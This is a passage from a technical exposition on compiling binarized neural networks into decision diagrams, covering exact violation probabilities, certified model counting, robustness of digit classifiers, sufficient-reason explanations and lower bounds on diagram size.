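With 256 inputs, this takes two passes instead of 256. The slopes also show which input probabilities need careful estimation. An error of 0.01 in P(B) changes P(y) by 0.0095, while the same error in P(A) changes it by 0.0002. The downward pass is called backpropagation in machine learning. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) uses it on compiled circuits to train the neural networks that supply the probabilities.

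**New input probabilities.** If the input probabilities change, we evaluate the same diagram again with the new numbers.

**Comparing two networks.** Two networks f and g disagree when (f AND NOT g) OR (NOT f AND g) is true. Suppose we replace the example network with one that computes A AND B. The two disagree only when B is 1 and A and C are 0, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. The replacement is no safer, because it has the same probability of proceeding into a hazard, 0.01. It proceeds on 10% of inputs instead of 19%, so it stops more often when there is no hazard.

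Apply requires both diagrams to follow the same order or vtree. If they don't, a randomized test that Bryant and colleagues call function hashing can check whether they are equivalent. It replaces the input probabilities with random elements of a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime, and evaluates both circuits. Different results prove that the functions differ. Two different functions can still give the same result, with probability at most about n/m for n variables and a field of m elements. For 256 variables and a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. The test doesn't measure how often the networks disagree.

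### Inputs that depend on each other

We have assumed so far that the input bits are independent. This is clearly false for images, since neighboring pixels tend to match, and the dependence can matter a lot for safety.

Suppose that B is more common when there is a hazard, with P(B | C) = 0.65 and P(B | NOT C) = 0.15. P(B) is still 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2, so each input has the same probability as before, and measuring only how often each bit is 1 would not reveal the change. But P(y AND C) is now 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.0325, more than three times the earlier figure.

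One solution is to describe the dependence with a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities for every setting of the variables it depends on (its parents). Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, explain how weighted model counting handles such distributions even though it multiplies one weight per literal. A simple way to do it here is to add two independent variables, U with probability 0.65 and V with probability 0.15, and define

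B = (C AND U) OR (NOT C AND V).

The unsafe condition A AND B AND C then becomes A AND U AND C, which has probability 0.0325. This encoding adds one variable for each row of a table, so a pixel that depends on eight neighbors needs 256 extra variables, and the combined formula may be much harder to compile than the network alone.

Another solution is to keep the network's diagram unchanged and represent the distribution with a second diagram. A probabilistic SDD (PSDD) is an SDD in which every element (pᵢ, sᵢ) also has a number θᵢ, the probability that its prime is the true one. The θ's in each partition add to 1. Once we know which prime is true, the variables on the left and right of the vtree split are independent. According to *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020), PSDDs can represent every distribution over Boolean variables. The θ's can be learned from data, as in *Structural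 Learning of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams under Partial Closed-World Assumption* (2021).

If the PSDD and the network's SDD follow the same vtree, we can go through them together. Let P(n, m) be the probability, under PSDD node n, that SDD node m is true. If n has elements (pᵢ, sᵢ, θᵢ) and m has elements (qⱼ, tⱼ), then

P(n, m) = Σ θᵢ · P(pᵢ, qⱼ) · P(sᵢ, tⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j.

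This proof is the same as the earlier one, except that the multiplication relies on independence within each case of the PSDD rather than independence overall. We still add because the cases are mutually exclusive.

Take the vtree that splits {A, B} from {C}. The PSDD has two cases at the top:

| Prime | θ | P(A) in this case | P(C) in this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
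| NOT B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04375 |

The SDD for the unsafe condition has the elements (A AND B, C) and (NOT (A AND B), false). Of the four pairs, only B with A AND B contributes to the probability. It gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.325 = 0.0325, the same result as before.

With caching, we compute each pair of nodes once, so the running time is at most proportional to the product of the two sizes. Sharing a vtree is the harder requirement, because a vtree that keeps the network's SDD small may suit the distribution badly, and vice versa.

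This method works only on circuits that follow a vtree. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) discusses this trade-off for D4, a compiler that turns CNF formulas into d-DNNF circuits. D4 can compile larger formulas than SDD compilers can, but its circuits can be used only with independent inputs. To use dependent inputs with D4, we have to encode the dependence in the formula before compiling it, as with U and V.

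### What "exact" means

A probability computed from a compiled diagram can be exact for the Boolean function, free of rounding error, or equal to the real-world probability of a violation, but none of these properties guarantees the others.

The induction proof shows that the computed probability is exact for the function the diagram represents. If rounding the weights changed a neuron's behavior, the diagram represents the rounded network rather than the original. A compiler bug could also change the function.

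Exact arithmetic uses fractions of whole numbers, which can become very long. Floating-point arithmetic is much faster but rounds at each step. Bryant proves that the resulting error stays small when no weight is negative. Multiplying two numbers adds their relative errors, but the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so the total can grow only with the number of variables. Adding two numbers carries over at most the larger of their relative errors. Each operation also adds a small rounding error of its own. For n variables, the relative error is at most (4n − 2)·ε, where ε is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision. With 256 inputs, this guarantees at least 12 correct digits, however many nodes the diagram has.

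The bound applies to OBDDs and to the circuits that D4 produces, in which every OR gate branches on one variable. SDDs can branch on whole formulas, so they have no such general bound. However, Bryant gives a rule for computing a bound for each diagram.

A bigger practical problem is numbers too large or too small to store. In Bryant's tests on competition formulas, 628 of 1,000 double-precision evaluations failed for this reason. Probabilities can't become too large, but double precision rounds the probability of a particular image to 0 if it has 1,100 independent pixels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Storing the exponent separately as a 64-bit number fixed all the failures and made evaluation only 7% slower. Exact fractions took about 52 times as long as this extended format and ran out of memory in 50 of the 1,000 cases.

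The error bound also assumes that the computation involves no subtraction. If the probability of failure is 10⁻²⁰, computing it in double precision as 1 minus the probability of success gives 0. It is better to compile the unsafe condition and compute its probability directly.

Whether the computed probability is exact for the real world also depends on things outside the diagram, including the input distribution and the meaning of each bit. In the example, C is an input to the network, so it represents a sensor's report of a hazard rather than the hazard itself. Suppose the sensor gives no false alarms but misses 20% of hazards. Then hazards are present on 12.5% of inputs, and the sensor misses them on 2.5% of inputs. On those, the network proceeds whenever B is 1, which has probability 0.2 if B is independent of the misses. The probability of proceeding into a real hazard is therefore 0.01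 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.015. The figure of 0.01 is correct for y AND C, but it omits the missed hazards, which account for a third of this total.

### Checking the compiled circuit by machine

A compiler is a large, heavily optimized program, and a wrong count looks just like a right one. Bryant and colleagues therefore designed a way to check its output. Their system takes a CNF formula and the circuit that D4 compiled from it, and generates a certificate, a file that contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. A separate checker then confirms that:

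- the inputs of every AND gate share no variables
- the inputs of every OR gate can't be true together
- every input that satisfies the formula makes the circuit true
- every input that makes the circuit true satisfies the formula.

If all four hold, the sums and products on the circuit give the correct count. Nobody needs to trust D4 or the program that wrote the proof, since a mistake in either would make the check fail. Bryant and colleagues wrote one version of the checker in Lean and used Lean to prove that both it and the program that computes weighted and unweighted counts are correct.

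Counting needs a stricter proof than SAT solving does. The formula "x₁ OR x₃" has six satisfying assignments over three variables. Adding the clause "x₂ OR NOT x₃" reduces the count to four, but a common type of SAT proof allows this step because the formula is still satisfiable. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier certification system for D4 relied on such proofs, and confirmed that the system could accept a wrong circuit.

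They tested their system on 180 formulas from a 2022 model counting competition. D4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the system fully verified 111 of these. Verification typically took about 12 times as long as compilation. They ran D4 thousands of times during the project and never found a wrong result.

That main test used a faster checker written in C, without a correctness proof. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, later found that this checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. One wrong count matched the correct one in its first 13 digits. The cause was a mistake in the code for handling large numbers, which a one-line change fixed. The Lean checker gave the right count for all 91, though its correctness proof depended on two unproved library lemmas, which Fichte and Szeider proved. These errors are a good argument for the verified Lean checker,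 which in Bryant and colleagues' tests was usually less than four times slower than the C program on all but the smallest problems.

To certify a result for the example network, we would give D4 the twelve clauses that encode it, plus the clauses "y" and "C". One assignment satisfies them all, and its weight is 0.01. The certificate would cover the step from clauses to circuit but not the step from network to clauses, so every check would still pass if someone had encoded h1 with the wrong threshold.

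Fichte and Szeider close this kind of gap by having the user prove in Lean that the formula's satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one to the objects of interest, so that the final theorem is about those objects. They turned the counts for 96 of the 180 competition formulas into Lean theorems, and in separate work proved the number of 8×8 Latin squares from its definition. For a neural network, the objects would be the inputs on which it is unsafe. Their theorems cover only unweighted counts, which is enough if all inputs are equally likely.

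The proof generator also cannot yet handle the SDDs that Shi and colleagues compile from networks, because it accepts only the type of circuit that D4 produces. Bryant and colleagues expect that extending it would take modest effort. For BNNs, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) certifies approximate counts.

### SDDs on top of a neural network

An SDD can also represent rules about a network's outputs, in which case the network doesn't need to be Boolean. Manginas and colleagues verify a driving system in which one ordinary image network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. Under the rules, the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must either brake or accelerate but not both. Only the rules are compiled into an SDD, and the networks' outputs become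 the probabilities at its leaves.

The resulting circuit computes

P(rules hold) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, this gives 0.724. The formula treats braking and accelerating as the two outcomes of a single choice. Treating them as independent bits would give 0.497, because 42% of the probability would go to doing both or neither.

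This probability describes the networks' uncertainty about a single image, not the fraction of images on which the vehicle breaks the rules. Manginas and colleagues ask whether the probability stays above 0.5 in the worst case when every pixel can change by up to a given amount.

Small changes in the image give each network output probability a range, and the task is to find the resulting range at the top of the circuit. The minimum and maximum always occur when each probability is at one end of its range, but with n probabilities there are 2ⁿ such combinations to try. Without a compiled circuit, each combination also requires a weighted model count.

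Interval arithmetic is a faster alternative that computes a range for each gate from the ranges of its inputs. In the example network, if P(A) is between 0.4 and 0.6, P(B) between 0.1 and 0.3, and P(C) between 0.05 and 0.2, the true range of P(y) is 0.088 to 0.294, but interval arithmetic on the OBDD gives 0.072 to 0.351. The computed range is wider because the top node uses both P(A) and 1 − P(A), and interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so both can be 0.6 at once even though they must sum to 1. The computed range always contains the true one, so a guarantee based on it is valid, but the method can fail to prove a guarantee that holds.

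Manginas and colleagues attached the circuit to the networks as extra layers and ran interval arithmetic through the whole system. They compared this with a hybrid that handles the circuit exactly, on the task of adding several handwritten digits. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, interval arithmetic proved 76.7% of cases robust, and the hybrid proved 78.3%. With changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid didn't finish any five-digit cases in 72 hours.

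On real driving images of 240×320 pixels, the interval method took about 0.09 seconds per image. It proved that the rules remain more likely than not to hold for 96.8% of images when the image changes by up to 0.00001, for 82.6% at 0.0001, and for none at 0.001. The system may be more robust than these figures show, because loose intervals may have caused some of the failed proofs. Most of the looseness in this experiment comes from the networks, since the rule circuit is tiny and handling it exactly gave nearly identical results.

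## Expected robustness and the handwritten-digit experiments

Shi and colleagues used compiled networks to measure the fewest input bits that must flip to change the output, both for single inputs and on average over every possible input. The probability of a violation doesn't measure how close the other inputs are to causing one. A network that correctly stops at a hazard might proceed if one sensor bit is faulty, or only if ten are.

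### Instance, model and maximum robustness

The instance robustness of a network on an input is the smallest number of input bits we have to flip to change the output. If the network gives the same output for every input, its robustness is infinite. Model robustness is the average instance robustness over all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs, and maximum robustness is the largest instance robustness over those inputs.

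For the example network, y = B AND (A OR NOT C):

| A | B | C | y | Smallest flips that change y | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A and B together, or B and C together | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B, or C | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, or C | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, or B | 1 |

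The values add up to 9, so the model robustness is 9/8. The maximum robustness is 2.

### Robustness of one input

On an OBDD, instance robustness is a shortest-path problem. We look for the cheapest path from the top node to the sink with the opposite output, where following an edge costs 0 if it matches the input and 1 if it doesn't. If d is the cost of reaching that sink from a node, then

d(node) = min(d(child on the matching edge), 1 + d(child on the other edge)).

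The sink we want has d = 0 and the other has d = ∞. We calculate d once per node, so the running time is linear in the size of the diagram. Shi and colleagues credit the method to *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), which introduced this kind of verification for classifiers compiled into decision diagrams.

Take the input A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, where y is 0, and the OBDD with the order A, B, C:

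| Node | Matching edge | Other edge | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests C | 0-sink: ∞ | 1-sink: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Tests B, after A = 0 | 0-sink: ∞ | node for C: 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Tests B, after A = 1 | 0-sink: ∞ | 1-sink: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Tests A | first node for B: 2 | second node for B: 1 + 1 | 2 |

The tie at the top node reflects the two pairs of flips in the earlier table.

### The average over all inputs

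Running this calculation on each of 2²⁵⁶ images is impossible, so Shi and colleagues handle whole sets of inputs at once. Their algorithm starts with all inputs that have output 1 and repeatedly strips away the ones nearest the boundary:

1. Let h₁ be the network's function f.
2. Let h₂ be true for the inputs that stay in h₁ whichever single bit we flip. To compute it, take the AND, over every variable X, of h₁ with X set to 1 and h₁ with X set to 0.
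3. Get h₃ from h₂ in the same way, and continue until the result is "false".
4. For each k, count the inputs that are in hₖ but not in hₖ₊₁. These have a robustness of exactly k, so multiply the count by k, and add up the results.
5. Do the same for NOT f, add the two totals, and divide by 2ⁿ.

This works because an input is at least k flips from the boundary exactly when the input and all its neighbors are at least k − 1 flips from the boundary.

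For the example network, h₁ is y. Setting B to 0 makes y false, so h₂ is also false, and all three inputs with output 1 have robustness 1. For the five inputs with output 0, we start with NOT y, which is "NOT B OR (NOT A AND C)". We set A to 0 and to 1 in this formula and take the AND of the two results, which gives "NOT B". Doing the same for C also gives "NOT B", and doing it for B gives "NOT A AND C". The AND of all three is "NOT A AND NOT B AND C", which is true only for the single input with robustness 2. The next round gives "false". The total is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 9, as before.

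We can get the total in a slightly shorter way by adding up the sizes of the sets, because an input with robustness k belongs to exactly k of them. Here that gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The same sum with weighted model counts in place of sizes gives the average robustness for any independent input probabilities. With P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.2 and P(C) = 0.1, every input has a robustness of at least 1, and the one with a robustness of 2 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the average is 1.04.

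With 256 pixels, each round combines 512 diagrams, and the result can grow with every step. Darwiche notes that the algorithm as a whole therefore has no polynomial guarantee, even when it starts from a small SDD.

### Why both problems are hard without a diagram

Shi and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given input has a robustness of at least k. A "no" answer is easy to check given an input fewer than k flips away with a different output. The hardness proof reduces from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether an OR of ANDs is true on every input. Given such a formula f over n variables, the proof adds a new variable z to form "f OR z". Any input with z = 0 then has a robustness of at least n + 1 exactly when f is true on every input.

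- If f is always true, then so is "f OR z". No flips can change the output, so the robustness is infinite and the answer is "yes".
- If f is sometimes false, the answer is "no". Should the chosen input make f false, flipping z changes the output. Otherwise, we can reach an input that makes f false by flipping at most n variables and leaving z at 0.

A fast method for computing robustness would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. In practice, SAT solvers can often still find the robustness of a single input by testing k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

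The average is harder. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether it reaches a given value is PP-hard, using only the part of the average that comes from inputs with output 1. This time f is an AND of ORs over n variables, and we form "f AND z". Every input that satisfies this formula has a robustness of 1, because flipping z makes it false. The robustness of these inputs therefore adds up to their number, and their part of the average is the model count of f divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If f is the example network's function, which has a model count of 3, this part is 3/16. A fast way to compare robustness with a threshold would therefore also give a fast way to compare model counts with a threshold.

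### Two networks that tell 1s from 2s

Shi and colleagues tested these methods on the USPS handwritten digits, using the convolutional networks for 16×16 images described earlier. They compiled the neurons with the exact Chan–Darwiche algorithm rather than rounding the weights, so each SDD gives the same output as its step network on every image.

They trained two networks with the same design to tell a 1 from a 2, starting from different random seeds:

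| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| SDD size | 3,653 | 440 |
| Model robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but Net 1's model robustness is more than three times as high. Net 2's maximum robustness is 13, so flipping at most 13 well-chosen pixels, about 5% of the total, can change its output for any image. For Net 1, at least one image requires 27 flips.

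Shi and colleagues conclude that of two networks with similar accuracy, the more robust one is preferable. Net 1 is also more robust on the test images, but by a smaller margin, a factor of 1.7. The paper also shows two test images, a 1 and a 2, on which flipping a single pixel changes Net 2's answer. An average does not reveal such cases, so for safety it may be more useful to report the share of inputs whose answer can be changed by flipping at most a given number of pixels. The algorithm already provides this, because it counts the inputs at each level of robustness.

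Two networks are a small sample. Tang and colleagues' ten 0-versus-1 networks, which have a similar design, had average robustness on dataset images ranging from 1.83 to 7.87, so large differences between similar networks seem to be common.

### What a high average can mean

High model robustness doesn't always indicate a good classifier. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculate it for an AND of k variables when all inputs are equally likely. On average, half of the variables are 0, and all of those have to be flipped to make the AND true. If all the variables are already 1, one flip makes it false. The model robustness is therefore k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. For an AND of 24 pixels this is about 12, which is higher than Net 1's, mainly because the AND outputs 0 on all but one in 17 million images.

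Net 1 must share this property to some extent. Diochnos and colleagues use a classic theorem that, among sets of inputs of a given size, Hamming balls have the fewest other inputs close to them. BDD4BNN compiles regions like these. So for given class sizes, average robustness is highest when one of the two classes is a Hamming ball. These digit networks take only 13×13 of the pixels as input, and with an even split the highest possible average for 169 pixels is about 5.7. An average of 11.77 is possible only if at least about 95% of all images get the same label.

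Much of Net 1's lead in model robustness could therefore come from how it labels images that don't look like anything in particular, though it is still 98% accurate on real digits. Net 2's score of 3.62 is low enough to be compatible with an even split.

### Which inputs should count

Model robustness weights all 2²⁵⁶ images equally, as if each pixel were chosen by a coin toss. Almost all such images are noise. Given 10,000 real digits, fewer than 10³⁴ of the about 10⁷⁷ possible images are within 20 pixel flips of at least one of them. Real digits therefore have practically no effect on the figures of 11.77 and 3.62.

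Tang and colleagues call the average over all inputs "not practically meaningful" and average over a sample from the dataset instead. This is reasonable, but they define the sample average as if the dataset were a random sample from the uniform distribution, which it clearly isn't. If it were, the two averages would be about the same, but for Net 1 they are 4.47 and 11.77. Computing the sample average also doesn't require a compiled network, since a SAT solver can handle each image separately, as it did in their experiments.

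For a safety claim, the relevant distribution is the one the system will meet in use. Software engineers call this the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use it to define unreliability as the probability that the next input is misclassified:

λ = Σ Op(x), summed over every misclassified input x,

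where Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. They warn that a test set may not follow this distribution, because people often collect similar numbers of examples for each class, however rare some classes are in use.

If the operational profile is known, a weighted model count can replace the uniform one, and the earlier methods for dependent inputs can represent dependencies between neighboring pixels. But λ also depends on the correct label of each input. A short formula defines correct behavior for "don't proceed when there is a hazard", but no such formula defines which images show a 1, so there is no formula for the correct label to combine with the network's diagram.

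Robustness avoids this problem by comparing the network with itself, but it therefore doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always answers "dogs", which is perfectly robust but useless. A change of answer can also be right. Flipping enough pixels turns a picture of a 1 into a picture of a 2, and a good classifier should then change its answer. If the original answer was wrong, the change may correct it. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which again requires correct labels.

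Zhao and colleagues get around the missing labels by dividing the input space into small cells. They assume that inputs with different correct labels are never very close together, so that all inputs in a small enough cell share one label. They then estimate the error rate λᵢ in each cell and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that an input falls there:

λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ.

Suppose 90% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1%, and 10% in cells with an error rate of 5%. Then λ is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. Zhao and colleagues estimate the error rates by sampling, but for a BNN, the exact counts that BDD4BNN produces for a region could replace these estimates if all inputs within a cell are equally likely. λ would still be an estimate because the weights are estimates. Their demonstration uses 62,500 cells to cover a two-dimensional square. The space of 256-pixel images is too large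 to cover this way, so a claim about digits would have to exclude inputs far from the known examples or make a cautious assumption about them.

### Pixels that matter and pixels that don't

Shi and colleagues trained another network to tell 0s from 1s, with an accuracy of 98.74%. They used its SDD, which has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, to examine the role of each pixel. This analysis doesn't depend on how likely each image is.

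One check was whether turning a pixel on can change the answer in only one direction. In the example network, changing A or B from 0 to 1 can only change y from 0 to 1, while changing C from 0 to 1 can only change y from 1 to 0. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) explains that people expect this of some features in many applications, so a violation can expose a fault in the classifier. In the digit network, most pixels can change the answer in only one direction, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's overall behavior is fairly simple.

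Other pixels never affect the network's output, whatever the image. Many of these lie along the right and bottom edges, where the filters never reach. More surprisingly, a block of pixels near the middle also has no effect. These pixels feed into only one of the second layer's outputs, and the SDD showed that the output neuron doesn't depend on it. This can happen when a weight is too small to ever change whether the sum crosses the threshold. The diagram proves that these pixels are unused, which testing sample images could only suggest.

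Shi and colleagues also computed the probability that each pixel is white, given that the network outputs "1". For the example network with equally likely inputs, the corresponding probabilities given y = 1 are 2/3 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. In the digit network, the middle pixels were somewhat more likely to be white, as we would expect for a 1. Unlike the other two results, this one assumes a distribution, again the uniform one.

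### Three pixels that decide the answer

An SDD can also help explain a single output. A prime-implicant explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does if any value is removed. When A = B = 1 and C = 0, the example network outputs 1, and the sufficient reasons are "A and B" and "B and NOT C".

Sufficient reasons can reveal unfair decisions. Darwiche calls a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, would reverse it. A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. If C were protected, the decision for A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 would be biased, because its only sufficient reason is "B and NOT C". The decision for A = B = 1, C = 0 would not be biased, because "A and B" is a sufficient reason that doesn't include C.

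Sufficient reasons are also closely related to robustness. To change an output, we have to break all of its sufficient reasons at once. For the input A = B = 0, C = 1, these are "NOT B" and "NOT A and C", so we must flip two variables, B and either A or C. Darwiche calls the OR of all the sufficient reasons the complete reason. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compute robustness directly from a circuit for the complete reason. Each literal has the value 1, an AND gate takes the minimum of its inputs, and an OR gate takes their sum. This is correct if the inputs of each OR gate share no variables. For the input above, the complete reason is "NOT B OR (NOT A AND C)", which gives 1 + min(1, 1) = 2.

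The calculation takes time linear in the size of the circuit. An extended version also finds every shortest way to change the decision. Ji and Darwiche applied it to random forests, which classify by a majority vote of decision trees, but the rule depends only on the circuit.

For one image of a 0 that the digit network classified correctly, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. For an image of a 1, the shortest sufficient reason consisted of patches of black pixels on the left and right and two white pixels in the center.

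Shi and colleagues used these guarantees to construct images that the network had to misclassify. They kept the three white pixels from the 0 and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, then did the reverse with the pixels from the 1. The network got both images wrong. They conclude that it has learned only which pixels best separate the training images, not the concepts of 0 and 1. The evidence for this is strong, although nobody is likely to draw such images by accident.

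Turning those three pixels white changes any answer of "1" to "0", so no image that the network labels as a 1 has a robustness above 3. In Net 1, by contrast, at least one image has a robustness of 27, so any sufficient reason for the opposite of the network's answer on that image must contain at least 27 pixels.

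## Why diagrams grow too large, and what binary inputs leave out

Compilation can run out of memory for three reasons. A single neuron may have no small diagram, neurons with small diagrams may combine into a function without one, and the count itself may be too hard for any method. The method also needs binary inputs and step activations, and more memory wouldn't remove those limits.

### When one neuron is already too hard

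Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, prove that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. With binary inputs, such a classifier is a step neuron. Their proof uses number partitioning, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

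To answer this with a compiler, we build a neuron whose weights are the numbers and whose threshold is half their total. Each input setting selects some of the numbers, and the opposite setting selects the rest. If no equal split exists, one selection sums to more than half the total and the other to less, so the neuron outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs. If an equal split exists, both of its groups reach the threshold, so the neuron outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs.

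| Weights | Threshold | Inputs with output 1 | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 of 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3.5 | 4 of 8 | none |

Counting on an OBDD takes linear time, so a fast compiler for neurons would also solve number partitioning quickly.

NP-hardness concerns only the compiler's running time, so a small diagram could still always exist but be hard to find. Abío and colleagues rule this out for OBDDs, assuming that "no" answers to NP-complete problems don't always have short proofs. A small OBDD could serve as such a proof, because we could use it to check quickly that moving the neuron's threshold by 1 makes no difference, and therefore that no selection of the weights adds up to exactly that threshold.

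Exponential lower bounds also exist without any unproved assumption. They use inputs arranged in a grid, where each weight has two 1s in binary, one for its row and one for its column. Here is the 2×2 case:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 5 = 0101 | 9 = 1001 |
| Row 2 | 6 = 0110 | 10 = 1010 |

We reach a threshold of 15 (1111 in binary) exactly by selecting one input in each row and each column. The two ways to do this are 5 + 10 and 9 + 6.

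*A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) proves that every DNNF for the n×n version of this neuron has size at least 2^Ω(n), which is exponential in n. The proof relies on decomposability. A DNNF of size s covers the satisfying assignments with at most s pieces, each an AND of two functions on separate groups of inputs. If a piece accepts two assignments, it must also accept any assignment that combines the first group from one with the second group from the other. For example, if the groups are the two rows and a piece accepts both 5 + 10 and 9 + 6, it must also accept 5 + 6, which is only 11 and should be rejected. An n×n grid has n! selections with one input per row and column, and each piece can cover only an exponentially small share of them, so the DNNF needs exponentially many pieces.

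OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs are all DNNFs, so for these neurons no variable order and no vtree gives a small diagram.

The proof of the older OBDD result, from a 1994 paper by Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, shows directly why the order doesn't matter. Abío and colleagues give a version for a grid of 2n×2n inputs whose threshold is half the total weight. Suppose we read the inputs in any order and stop once they have touched n different rows or n different columns. Whatever values those inputs have, we can choose the rest so that the sum equals the threshold. Two settings with different sums so far must therefore lead to different nodes, since the choice that brings the lower sum exactly to the threshold takes the higher one past it. Of the inputs read, n lie in different rows or different columns, and their 2ⁿ settings all give different sums, so the OBDD has at least 2ⁿ nodes.

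Chubarian and Turán cite a stronger bound by Takenaga and colleagues, whose exponent grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

These theorems give only weak bounds for networks of practical size. For a 16×16 grid, the Hosaka bound guarantees only 2⁸ = 256 nodes, and the neuron needs weights of up to ten digits. Shi and colleagues ran out of memory with 256 inputs and five-digit weights, which a minimum of 256 nodes doesn't explain. A better input order might have helped, but there are too many to try them all. Tang and colleagues point out that n inputs have n! orders, which is 362,880 for a 3×3 filter and about 21 trillion for a 4×4 one.

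All of these hard cases depend on precise weights, and neurons with weights of ±1 always have small OBDDs.

### Small neurons that combine into a large function

With two layers, weights of ±1 are enough to force an exponential diagram. Take an n×n grid of inputs again, with these neurons:

- one hidden neuron per row, which outputs 1 if at least one input in the row is 1
- one hidden neuron per column, which outputs 1 if at most one input in the column is 1
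- an output neuron that computes the AND of all the hidden neurons.

If every row has at least one 1, the grid has at least n of them, and if every column has at most one, the grid has at most n. The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when each row and each column contains a single 1. Each hidden neuron has an OBDD with fewer than 2n nodes under any variable order. But de Colnet's argument about pieces applies to this function too, so every DNNF for the whole network is exponential in n.

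If we read the grid row by row, the diagram has to record which columns already contain a 1. With n columns there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is a manageable 65,536 for a 16×16 image but 268 million for a 28×28 image.

In a dense layer, every neuron reads every input, so the diagram has to track all the neurons' running totals together. Suppose ten binarized neurons read 64 inputs. After 32 inputs, each neuron has counted between 0 and 32 true literals, so the ten counts have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. The 32 inputs have only 4.3 billion settings, so each setting could produce a different combination and need its own node. BDD4BNN timed out on a network of this shape when it tried to compile all inputs.

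Small local filters limit how much the diagram has to record. In Shi and colleagues' convolutional networks, the 5×5 blocks that feed the nine second-layer neurons overlap by only one row or column. Once the leftmost five columns of the image have been read, the rest of the computation depends only on the 13 pixels in the shared column and the outputs of the three neurons whose blocks are complete. The 2⁶⁵ possible settings of those 65 pixels therefore leave at most 2¹³ × 2³ = 65,536 different functions of the remaining pixels.

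### Large diagrams on the way to a small one

An intermediate diagram can be larger than the final one, even in the example network. With the order B, A, C, the OBDD for h1 has four decision nodes and the one for y has three.

De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation*, prove that the difference can be exponential. They use Tseitin formulas, which put a variable on each edge of a graph and require the number of true edges at each corner to be odd or even. Take a triangle with edges x, y and z:

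- exactly one of x and z is true
- x and y are equal
- y and z are equal.

The last two conditions make x and z equal, which contradicts the first. In general, every edge touches two corners, so a connected graph with an odd number of "odd" corners has no solution, and the diagram for its formula is "false".

A bottom-up compiler starts from the clauses and combines them with AND, without detecting the contradiction in advance. De Colnet and Mengel show that for suitable graphs with n edges, some intermediate diagram must have size 2^Ω(n). Before the contradiction appears, the compiler has to represent a large satisfiable part of the system, and such parts have no small DNNF. The theorem holds for any order of combining the clauses, even if the compiler can switch to a different vtree at any point.

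The result extends to formulas with solutions. This matters because there is little reason to compile a formula without solutions, which a SAT solver would usually detect with less computation. If we add a new literal x to every clause of such a formula, it becomes equivalent to x, which has a diagram of size 1. Compiling it still takes exponential space, because setting x to false in every intermediate diagram would give a compilation of the original formula with diagrams that are no larger.

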